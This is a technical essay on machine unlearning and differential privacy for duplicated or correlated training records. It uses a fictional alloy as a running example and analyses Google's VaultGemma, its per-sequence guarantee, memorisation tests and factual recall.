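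A deletion procedure that uses only the model and the list of records to delete may lack information it needs. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model yet require very different results after the same deletion. For example, a model that stores only whether the halvorite data sheet occurred in its training data is the same whether the data contained one copy or two. If one copy is listed for deletion, retraining gives "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second, and the procedure cannot determine from the model and the list which is right. Storing the number of copies in the model would solve the problem, but the model would then retain more about its training data than ordinary learning requires.

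In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) cite a proof that exact deletion may require storing the entire dataset, even for a linear classifier. They propose a weaker definition of deletion, which protects only against an attacker who sees what the system has stored. Under this definition, if a classifier depends on a small subset of its training data and the system keeps none of the rest, the developer doesn't have to do anything to delete a record outside that subset.

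### Retraining, in whole or in part

Full retraining keeps ε at zero, so extra copies on the list cannot weaken its certificate. However, they can increase the computation needed if a method saves work by retraining only part of the model.

One such method is SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. It splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained a listed record. With 20 shards, deleting one page requires retraining one model, but deleting a hundred pages scattered at random will probably require retraining all 20. Putting all the copies in the same shard would limit the retraining to one model, but the developer would have to identify them before training.

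Another approach replays part of the original training run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that logs the order of the records, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves the model at intervals. To delete records, the method starts from the last version saved before training reached any of them, then repeats the rest of the run with blanks in their place. The result is bit-for-bit identical to a separate run with the same blanks.

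The saving depends on how early the first listed record appears in training. If m records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the earliest comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run. The table compares this fraction with the figure for the 20 shards.

| Listed pages, m | Share of 20 shards to retrain | Share of the run to replay |
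|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

With either method, the first few copies eliminate most of the saving over a full training run. Further copies add almost no computation, because the total never exceeds one full run. This holds when all the copies are on a single list. If the 600 reposts arrived as separate requests and the developer acted on each immediately, there could be 600 replays.

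Abdullah X tested replay on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model that he trained further on 20,256 sequences. After he deleted a random 1,013 of them, all 2.78 billion parameters matched those of the comparison run. The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training, which took 3,183. The method also needs its log from the start, so a developer can't apply it to a model trained without one. The demonstrations ran on single graphics processors with fixed software, whereas large models train on thousands of processors at once.

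Deletion that exactly matches retraining can also expose records that nobody deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works by deleting copies. Suppose a database publishes a count of the items whose number of copies leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. An attacker owns 30 copies of one item and deletes two. If those were the only copies, 28 are left, with remainder 1, and the count stays the same. If somebody else also has a copy, 29 are left, with remainder 2, and the count goes up by one, so the attacker learns that another copy exists. By repeating this for many items, the attacker can reconstruct most of the other people's data, even if the published counts are only approximate.

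### Certified methods for neural networks

Several recent methods combine some retraining with noise, in the hope of certifying a neural network for less than the cost of a full run. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, go back to a saved version of the model from K steps before the end, train for K steps on the remaining records, and add Gaussian noise once at the end. The standard deviation of the noise is

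σ = 2mG·h(K)·√(2 log(1.25/δ))/(Lnε),

where G limits the gradient and L limits how quickly it can change. The noise is proportional to m/n, the listed share of the training data, so twice as many copies need twice as much noise. The factor h(K) falls to zero as K approaches the full number of steps, when the method becomes ordinary retraining.

h(K) falls substantially only when nearly all of the training steps are redone. If the step size times L is 0.01, training lasts 1,000 steps and m is much smaller than n, redoing the last 740 steps lowers the noise by only about 7.5%. Reducing the noise tenfold requires redoing all but about ten steps. A developer who wants to cover ten times as many records without adding noise may therefore have to repeat nearly the whole run.

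Mu and Klabjan tested removing 1% to 2% of the data. They removed everything that belonged to certain people, such as all the photographs of some celebrities in a dataset of faces, so the removed records were more closely related than a random selection would be. On the faces, a version that redid 74% of training with a fixed σ of 0.01 scored 0.953 out of 1 on test images, against 0.984 for a full retrain without noise. The experiments did not quite meet the theorem's assumptions that every step uses all the data and that G and L are known, because they used large batches and estimated the two constants by sampling.

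Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on m altogether. Their method first scales the parameters down, if necessary, until the vector they form has a length of at most C₀. It then takes T training steps of size γ on the remaining records, capping each gradient at C₁ and adding noise every time. Ordinary fine-tuning follows. The noise in each step has variance

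σ² = 9 log(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(ε²T).

The proof depends only on the maximum distance between two starting models, and makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. After scaling, that distance is at most 2C₀, whether the models' training data differ in one record or in a tenth of the corpus. The method in effect treats everything in the original model as secret, so adding records to the removal list does not add anything more to hide. However, unlisted copies remain in the data used for later fine-tuning.

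This treatment damages the original model. In one test, each of 30 noisy steps also halved every parameter, which shrinks the original values by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then recovered during fine-tuning and overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass over the data. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier training must have survived. Their networks had about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, and each list was a random 10% of the data. At ε = 1, the larger network reached 40% accuracy on small photographs after 10 passes, compared with 18% for retraining. It needed 23 passes to reach 50% accuracy, while retraining needed 30.

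They also compared the method with DP-SGD, using enough noise in DP-SGD to cover the whole list through group privacy. By their formula, the noise's standard deviation grows at least in proportion to the number of listed records. On a task with 100 kinds of object, where only the last few layers needed a certificate, DP-SGD never got above 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. Noisy fine-tuning at ε = 1 reached 60% after 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining needed.

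Model size replaces the number of records to remove as the main difficulty. Each step adds noise to every parameter, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In the test with 30 noisy steps, σ was 0.25 and the network had 20,000 parameters, so each step added a vector of length about 35 to a parameter vector whose initial length was at most 20. With a billion parameters and the same σ, the noise vector's length would be about 7,900. Koloskova and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses it by adding the noise to one subspace of the parameters at a time.

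## What a per-record guarantee says when records are correlated

All these certificates leave the unlisted records in the training data. If those records repeat the content of the listed ones, the records are correlated, meaning that anyone who has read some of them can predict the rest. Privacy researchers have disagreed since 2011 about how much a per-record guarantee is worth in that case. Both sides accept the same mathematics but differ mainly over what the guarantee is for.

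### A noisy count

Suppose the secret is whether the alloy halvorite melts above 1,300 °C, and k pages in a corpus give the right answer. A developer publishes the number of pages that answer "yes", plus random noise, instead of training a language model. The true count is k if halvorite melts above 1,300 °C and 0 if it doesn't. The noise has a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, so the published number's probability density at a distance x from the true count is proportional to e^(−ε|x|).

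Removing one page, or changing its answer, shifts the count by at most 1. This changes the probability density of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published number is ε-differentially private for each page. But changing the secret from "no" to "yes" shifts the count by k. A published number can therefore be e^(kε) times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no", and an observer's odds on "yes" can change by the same factor.

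An observer who initially considers "yes" and "no" equally likely should guess "yes" when the published number is above k/2 and "no" otherwise. This rule gives the wrong answer with probability ½e^(−kε/2). The last column of the table shows what happens after the developer deletes one page perfectly, by recounting the remaining pages and adding fresh noise. All figures are for ε = 0.1.

| Pages, k | Correct guesses | Correct guesses after deleting one page |
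|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 68.1% |
| 100 | 99.66% | 99.65% |

Deletion leaves the observer guessing no better than chance when there is a single page, but it makes almost no difference when there are 100, even though the deletion was exact and its certificate has ε = 0.

The factor e^(kε) also appears in group privacy, where the observer wants to know whether the k pages were in the data. In the counting example, the observer already knows they were and wants to know what they contain.

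### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala drew attention to the problem in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), using a contagious disease as one example. A noisy count of patients can reveal a person's condition to someone who knows that the person's close family are in the same database, because family members are likely to be ill or well together.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala retell another case in a later paper, *Pufferfish*. The exact sum of each pair of neighbouring counts in a table of k counts is already public, so any one count determines all the others. A differentially private release then adds independent Laplace noise to every count. Each noisy count gives a separate estimate of the first count, and averaging these estimates cuts the variance of the error from 2/ε² to 2/(kε²). With ε = 0.1 and 100 counts, averaging reduces the typical error from about 14 to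 1.4.

No release can be both useful and private against every possible observer. A useful release procedure must give clearly different outputs for at least two datasets. An observer who is certain that the data is one of those two, and that the secret is true in one and false in the other, can learn the secret from the output.

In *Pufferfish*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that protecting against all such observers would require the probability of any output to differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two datasets. A model trained on the whole web would then be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on blank pages. So a guarantee that limits what people can infer has to assume something about the data or the observer.

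### Definitions that allow for correlation

The simplest repair is group differential privacy. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives a version in which the developer names groups of records in advance, and the ε limit must hold for any two datasets that differ only in one group's records. If the 100 halvorite pages form a group, the noise in the count needs a scale of 100/ε instead of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,400, which protects the secret but makes the published count useless, because the true count can't exceed 100.

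Pufferfish privacy protects facts instead of records. It requires a list of possible secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions θ, each describing one way in which the data might have come about. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every pair of secrets s and s′, every θ that allows both, and every output w,

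Pr[M(data) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) = w | s′, θ],

and if the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. An observer who believes θ and thinks s twice as likely as s′ will then think it at most 2e^ε times as likely after seeing the output.

The probabilities in this inequality cover the data as well as the procedure's randomness, so the inequality accounts for everything the other pages reveal about the secret. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that ordinary ε-differential privacy is the special case in which the presence and content of each record are independent of all the others. If the set of distributions includes any in which records are correlated, some ε-differentially private procedures change an observer's odds by a factor of more than e^ε.

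Pufferfish came without a general method for satisfying it, and Song and colleagues later supplied one. Their method needs less noise than group privacy when many records are correlated but most of the correlations are weak. In one of their examples, a log records a person's physical activity at T moments, and the aim is to hide what the person was doing at any one moment. Group privacy treats the whole log as one group and needs noise of about T/ε. Pufferfish needs noise in proportion to the time it takes for one activity to stop predicting later ones, which can be much shorter than the whole log.

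*Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) proposes a narrower definition called dependent differential privacy. It counts two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one record and in any changes this causes in up to L − 1 others. In the paper's basic example, two records have values between 0 and 1, and the second is half determined by the first and half random. Changing the first from 0 to 1 raises the second by 0.5 and their sum by 1.5. If the sum is published with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, it can change an observer's odds on the first record's value by a factor of e^(1.5ε), rather than the e^ε that the per-record guarantee suggests.

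A cautious developer could treat both records as copies and double the noise. Liu and colleagues instead give each pair of records a dependence coefficient, ρ, between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (fully dependent). The noise has to cover

Δᵢ + Σⱼ ρᵢⱼΔⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the most that record i can change the result and the sum runs over the records that depend on it. In the example ρ is 0.5, so 1.5 times the original noise is enough. A hundred exact copies, with ρ = 1 for every pair, get no discount.

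They also tested an attack on real data from Gowalla, a social network on which people recorded the places they visited. They grouped 6,969 users by location and published the noisy centres of the groups. An attacker who used friendships to guess a user's location learned more than differential privacy appeared to allow, even when knowing the locations of only about half the other users. But they exaggerated the leak by comparing the attacker's final uncertainty with that of someone who ignored friendships. Their measure therefore includes whatever the attacker could infer from the friends' locations without the published centres.

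### What the developer would have to know

All three definitions work only if somebody describes the correlation correctly in advance.

| Definition | What the ε limit covers | What the developer must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Per-record differential privacy | One record | Nothing about how records are related |
| Group differential privacy | All the records in any one named group | Which records belong together |
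| Pufferfish | Each pair of secrets | The secrets, and every plausible way the data could have come about |
| Dependent differential privacy | One record and those that depend on it | The largest number of dependent records, and the strength of each link |

For a fact in web text, nobody knows which pages belong to its group. Identifying the halvorite group requires finding all 1,000 pages, including the forum post about a furnace that is seven degrees too cool. Most of those pages also state other facts, each with its own group.

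Pufferfish requires a realistic model of how web pages are produced, including who copies whom and how often authors make mistakes. Song and colleagues prove that if the real distribution lies outside the assumed set, ε rises by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the real and assumed probabilities of a whole dataset, given the secret. This increase can be small for a small dataset but large for a large one. For example, suppose that the pages are independent once the secret is fixed, and that the assumed probability of each page's content is off by 1%. Over 1,000 pages, the errors can multiply to a factor of about 21,000, which raises the bound from ε = 0.1 to ε = 20.

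Dependence coefficients are no easier to obtain. Song and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues do not explain how to calculate them from a set of plausible distributions. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, concludes that the coefficients may be too high or too low when the developer only partly knows the correlation.

Paraphrases and documents that state the same fact can warrant a high coefficient even when their wording differs. The laboratory report and the supplier's data sheet both give a melting point of 1,347 °C because they describe the same alloy. If the alloy melted at 1,250 °C, both would give that figure instead. For a procedure that depends only on the melting point, their coefficient is close to 1 even if they share no sentences.

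This also makes facts harder to protect than activity logs. *Dependent differential privacy for correlated data* describes a method for chains of records in which each record depends directly only on the one before. The noise it adds doesn't grow with the length of the chain, whereas the noise in Liu and colleagues' method grows in proportion to that length. Pages about halvorite don't form such a chain because they all depend on the alloy itself, so the thousandth page is tied to its melting point as closely as the second.

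A developer who knew which pages state or imply the figure could protect it without any of these definitions, by leaving those pages out of the training data.

### The causal reading

The best reply to these objections is that differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much one record can affect the output, not on what an observer can infer. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue that the guarantee is causal in this sense and needs no assumption about the other records.

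In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer also reveals something about her. Between cases in which Ada has the disease and cases in which she doesn't, Byron's answer tends to differ too. The probability of a given survey result can then differ by more than a factor of e^ε. Statisticians call this comparison conditioning, and a per-record limit on the difference does require independent records.

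Now suppose that somebody changes Ada's answer on the form and nothing else. Byron's answer stays as it was, and the probability of any result changes by at most e^ε. This is an intervention, which the notation of causal inference marks with "do":

Pr[output = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)].

Dᵢ is the data that person i contributes, and d and d′ are any two values it could take. Tschantz and colleagues prove that every ε-differentially private procedure satisfies this inequality, however the records are related. They also prove the converse, that a procedure satisfying it for every possible distribution of the data is ε-differentially private.

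The limit covers the effect of changing Ada's answer, but not the effect of changing her genes. Changing her genes would affect both her answer and Byron's, so the effect on the result could be twice as large. Changing Byron's genes would affect only his own answer, because a child's genes don't determine a parent's. Tschantz and colleagues connect this to a distinction by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you". Differential privacy protects the second kind, the information a person chooses to hand over.

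The no-free-lunch result strengthens this reply, because any useful promise about inference rests on assumptions that may be false, while the causal promise rests on none. The causal promise also suits Ada's decision. She can't choose her genes or stop Byron from answering, but she can choose whether to hand in her own form, and the guarantee limits how much that choice can affect the result. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept that the per-record statement is true whatever distribution produced the data, and that differential privacy is often suitable for a person whose only choice is to opt out. They add that when records are correlated, deleting one does not limit what people can infer about it, so users may want to act together.

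### What the causal claim leaves in place

Unlike Ada, someone who wants a model to be unable to supply halvorite's melting point cares about the model's answer, whichever page it came from. Song and colleagues make a similar point about their activity log. Log entries do not choose whether to be included, so hiding whether an entry was included is not enough. The same is true of web pages.

Repetition can even make the causal claim easier to satisfy. Suppose a program answers with the figure that most of the 1,000 pages give. Deleting any one page doesn't change the answer, so each page in this corpus has zero causal effect. The developer can truthfully certify that a deleted page has no remaining influence, even though the program still answers 1,347 °C. Similarly, Google says that VaultGemma can generally supply facts found in many training sequences, despite its per-sequence guarantee.

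The causal claim also covers only what happens after a record enters training, but web pages affect one another before that. Of the 1,000 halvorite pages, 950 repeat or restate the supplier's data sheet. If the supplier had never published the sheet, only the 50 same-fact documents would exist. Deleting the supplier's page from the training data does not undo the copying. Kifer and Machanavajjhala make this point about social networks, where a person can influence others and deleting that person's data afterwards need not hide the influence.

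### Deletion requests can create correlation

Deletions can make records correlated even if they started out independent. Chourasia and Shah (2023) show this in *Forget Unlearning* with a database of three numbers: −2, 2 and a third that is either −1 or 1. The owner publishes the sum, which is −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The owner then publishes the sum of the remaining numbers.

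If the third number was −1, only 2 remains, and if it was 1, only −2 remains. An observer who sees just the final sum, but knows how people react to the first sum, can therefore tell which number the owner deleted. Although the deletion was exact, the choice of which other records to delete depended on the deleted number and so revealed it.

Chourasia and Shah prove that this can happen even under a guarantee written for requests that depend on earlier releases. They construct a procedure with ε = 0 and δ = 0 from which an observer can identify a record deleted in the tenth request with at least 99.2% probability, using only the model released after that request. The construction is artificial, and the observer has to design the rule people follow when making requests. A milder version could occur with text. If a released model reproduces data sheets and the owners of all the halvorite pages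 respond by asking for deletion, the next model will reproduce the sheets for similar alloys but not for halvorite. Someone who knows how such owners behave can guess that they had their pages deleted.

Their remedy is to compare the new model with the output of a procedure that never had access to the deleted record or to any request it influenced, rather than with a retrained model, because the remaining records may already reflect the deleted one. A deletion method meets this standard if it works for requests fixed in advance and is differentially private for the remaining records. If the people making requests have seen p earlier models, the guarantee weakens from ε_dd to ε_dd + p·ε_dp, where ε_dd is the limit for fixed requests and ε_dp is the privacy limit for the remaining records, both measured by Rényi divergence. They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary.

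This standard is stricter than a comparison with retraining when deletion requests depend on published models, but it does not help with unlisted copies. The procedure used for comparison, like the retraining baseline, can still learn the melting point from halvorite pages that are not on the deletion list.

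## A language model trained with a per-sequence guarantee

Google's VaultGemma is a complete language model trained under a per-record guarantee, so it shows how much such a guarantee achieves when the same text occurs many times in real data. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with DP-SGD and released it in September 2025. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first language model of that size trained this way, and no larger one appears to have followed. A June 2026 talk by the first author of VaultGemma's technical report, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), was about adapting existing models to private data.

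According to the technical report, *VaultGemma*, Google trained the model on the same mixture of web documents, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy. The mixture contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion records of 1,024 tokens each. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 records, drawn at random. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the gradient cap, which by Google's accounting gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each record.

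These settings give a rough idea of why repetition matters. On average, a record is used in about four of the 100,000 steps. If its gradient always has the maximum length and points in the same direction, its contributions add up to about 4 times the cap. The noise in that direction builds up to about 194 times the cap over the whole run (0.614 × √100,000). One record's total contribution is therefore about 2% of the noise, and it would take about 48 identical records to match the noise. Real gradients change direction and shrink during training, so a model may need many more copies to learn a passage.

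### How one document becomes many records

Google weighted its data sources by quality, so the pipeline drew some documents more often than others. It drew documents up to seven times, but fewer than three times for most sources.

If the pipeline drew the halvorite handbook seven times, the two sequences that give the melting point would become 14 records. The group ε for those records would be 28, even though the corpus has only one copy of the handbook. Copies on the web multiply the number of records further. A one-page data sheet on ten websites could occupy 70 sequences if the pipeline drew each page seven times. Packing occasionally reduces the number, because two short pages about halvorite can land in the same sequence and count as one record.

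Google chose sequences of 1,024 tokens to reduce computation, so that it could use the large batches that private training requires. That length has no special meaning for privacy. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the whole handbook could have fitted into one record. In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna describe the sequence as a natural unit for this mixture of data, but add that protection per user would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom.

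### What the guarantee allows for several copies

Sinha and McKenna state that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence. This follows from the guarantee, at least for facts that are hard to guess. If 1 in 10,000 models would give halvorite's melting point by chance, training on one sequence that states it can raise this to at most 7.4 in 10,000. They add that the model's answers will be "statistically similar" to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. That description is generous for a yes-or-no question, where chance alone gives the right answer half the time, because an ε of 2 allows the share of models that answer correctly to rise from 50% to about 93%. They also claim that the model can generally supply a fact found in many sequences. This is an expectation about how training works, since differential privacy never guarantees that a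 model learns something. Google does not say how many sequences count as "many".

The group formula gives the limits in between. The table applies the textbook form of δ, k·e^(kε)·δ, and the tighter series to VaultGemma's values.

| Sequences, k | Group ε | Factor e^(kε) | δ, textbook form | δ, series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.00000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.0009 | 0.00002 |
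| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.53 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | 280 | 3.4 |

A document that the pipeline drew seven times, with one sequence each time, therefore has a group ε of 14 and, by the textbook form, a δ of about 0.0009. From 11 sequences, the textbook δ exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. The δ from the series first exceeds 1 at 13 sequences.

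The guarantee also stops helping sooner when the content is easier to guess. For the melting point, with its chance rate of 1 in 10,000, the factor e^(kε) alone raises the limit to about 4% with three sequences, 30% with four and above 100% with five. A SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters that software computes as a file's fingerprint, is much harder to guess. The chance of guessing the second half from the first is about 1 in 10²⁴, so even a factor of several billion makes no practical difference and only δ matters. By the series, at most 0.002% of models could complete a hash that occurred in seven sequences. The limit is 0.8% for ten sequences, 6% for 11 and 46% for 12. The same guarantee therefore stays useful for more than twice as many copies of a random string as of a four-digit figure. Hazardous knowledge may be closer to the four-digit figure if a model can narrow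 down the answer from related text.

An analysis specific to DP-SGD, like Ganesh's, would give a finite ε at the published δ for 13 sequences or for 1,000, though ε would still rise with the number of copies. Outsiders cannot reproduce Google's accounting exactly. *Two numbers from VaultGemma* (Dreben, 2026) lists six details missing from the public materials, including the sampling rate, the size of the gradient cap and the version of the accounting software. The data and batch sizes give an estimated sampling rate of about 1 in 24,500 per step.

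### Two memorisation tests with different results

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by drawing about a million samples from the training data, spread uniformly over its sources. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether its next 50 matched the original, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. Google found no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some.

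Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used the same lengths but chose the passages differently. They started from an existing benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train language models. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, where its first 50 tokens have only one continuation. The benchmark leaves out passages that merely repeat the same few tokens and passages whose ending already appears in the beginning. After converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 passages.

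| Model | Exact, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not tested |

VaultGemma thus completed about 1,100 passages word for word, roughly 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. One completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash. When Diwan and colleagues asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma completed 4.3% of the passages and Gemma 2 2B 7.8%.

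The two results are compatible. Zero matches in a million samples puts the true rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, but that could still be about 38,000 of VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences. If each of the 1,100 completed passages occurred in ten training sequences, a random million sequences would include, on average, about one of those 11,000, and the test would also have to start in the right place within it. Dreben concludes that neither result contradicts the formal guarantee. He argues that developers should announce before release which memorisation tests they will accept as evidence, so that nobody can dismiss a later result because of how the testers chose the passages.

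The second test is weaker evidence about repetition than its headline figure suggests. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm that it contains the 14,460 passages or count how often they occur. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, but some are boilerplate and probably occur far more often. For example, VaultGemma completed part of a template file that Apple's Xcode software puts into new iPhone apps. Diwan and colleagues do not report how the completion rate changes with the number of copies, so their results can't show how much each copy adds to it.

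The comparison with Gemma 2 2B doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy either. Google trained VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B on the same data mixture, but Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B matches VaultGemma in size and also completed more passages, but Meta trained it on different data.

The guarantee helps explain the 7.6%. If all 14,460 passages were as hard to guess as the hash and none occurred in more than seven training sequences, the model would complete fewer than one on average, at a rate of 0.002%, rather than 1,100. So if Google implemented the guarantee correctly, nearly all the completed passages either occurred in more than seven sequences or were partly predictable from other text, such as near-duplicates. Both explanations involve some kind of repetition, though the second could also include passages so conventional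 that a good model can complete them without having seen them.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence giving somebody's telephone number. Two answers contained details of real people that the researchers could verify on the web. They say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they can't check whether the details were in the training data.

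Google does not appear to have replied to their paper, but it did respond to a different complaint on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the discussion *What does vaultGemma Consider as PII*, the user samairtimer had prompted the model for contact details and received an email address. A Google account answered that the address was fictional and that differential privacy protects "unique, low-frequency data belonging to any single individual". This explanation correctly limits the protection to rare data, but it suggests that the guarantee covers all of a person's data, when it covers only a single sequence. For a person whose details occur in 50 sequences, the group ε is 100.

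### How much factual knowledge remains

A person who wants halvorite's melting point doesn't need the exact wording of the data sheet, so tests of factual recall are more relevant here than tests of word-for-word completion. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma answered 11.24% correctly. Gemma 3 1B, which Google treats as its non-private counterpart, scored 39.75%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6.00%.

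VaultGemma can therefore recall some facts despite the noise, but far fewer than an ordinary model of its size. The scores are limited evidence of how much the noise suppresses factual recall, because some of the missing trivia answers may reflect a weaker model in general. VaultGemma also did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene and requires little factual recall. It scored 39.09%, compared with 61.04% for Gemma 3 and 47.91% for GPT-2. The TriviaQA result also doesn't separate facts that occur in three sequences from facts that occur in three thousand.

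In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured factual accuracy in longer texts. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model then split the text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The figures below are the average percentage of claims that the checking model marked correct.

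| Topics | GPT-2 1.5B | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 27.7 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| Science articles created after 2020 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Random older articles | 17.6 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 |

On the AI topics, most of which did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2, VaultGemma came within about six points of Gemma 2. On the science topics it did no better than GPT-2, even though its training data probably included the articles and GPT-2's could not have. One possible reason is that thousands of pages discuss an AI product such as DALL-E, while few discuss a science topic such as follicular drug delivery. That would fit Google's statement about facts in many sequences, but Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often the facts occurred in VaultGemma's data. The automatic scoring is also imprecise. In a related experiment,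 people's judgements of whether the article supported a claim agreed only weakly to moderately with the scoring model's.

In a separate experiment, the researchers controlled the number of copies. They invented 30 facts about fictional places, such as a country's capital or currency, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes with different amounts of noise. Each fact occurred between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5. Without noise, a version of GPT-2 that already knew English learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60. A version that started from random parameters needed 30 occurrences per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned none at any lower ε.

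These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma, which learned facts with an ε of 2. The experiment used only about 580 sentences in batches of 64, so the noise was large compared with the whole training signal. VaultGemma's batches were about 8,000 times larger, with a similar amount of noise in each. The experiment is more useful as a check on the group formula. Sixty copies at ε = 13 have a group ε of about 800, which rules out nothing in practice, yet the model could not recall any of those facts.

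## How often a fact recurs in web text, and how much each copy adds

How well a per-record guarantee protects a fact depends on how many training records contain it and how much each one adds to what the model learns. Nobody outside Google can measure either quantity for VaultGemma, but researchers have estimated both for public corpora and models trained on them.

### Counting repeated strings

Exact repetitions are the easiest to count. A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to read through for every query, so researchers build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted like dictionary entries by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a given string are next to each other. A program finds the first and last of these entries by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The distance between the two entries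 gives the count.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes indexes of this kind for four public collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes, but it can stay on an ordinary disk. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a string's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index, searches raw bytes instead of tokens, and is designed to cover even larger collections.

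*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes repetition as following a power law, in which a small share of the text is repeated very many times. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) gives figures for SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens. More than 50 million sequences of 100 tokens occur in it at least 100 times, more than 700,000 at least 1,000 times, and more than 30,000 at least 10,000 times. SlimPajama's makers had already removed near-identical documents, so these sequences recur in documents that otherwise differ.

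A string count gives the exact number of times a wording appears, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. Searching for "halvorite melts at 1,347 °C" would find every repost of the supplier's data sheet that contains those words. It would miss a paraphrase that describes the alloy as "turning liquid" at that temperature, and a forum post about a furnace that is seven degrees too cool to melt the alloy. Searching for "1,347" alone would find more of the relevant pages, but also many unrelated prices and page numbers, and it would still miss the forum post.

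### Counting documents that state a fact

Researchers use entity linking to count documents by what they are about. Software finds the names in a text and matches each to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied it to five corpora totalling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For questions from trivia sets, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

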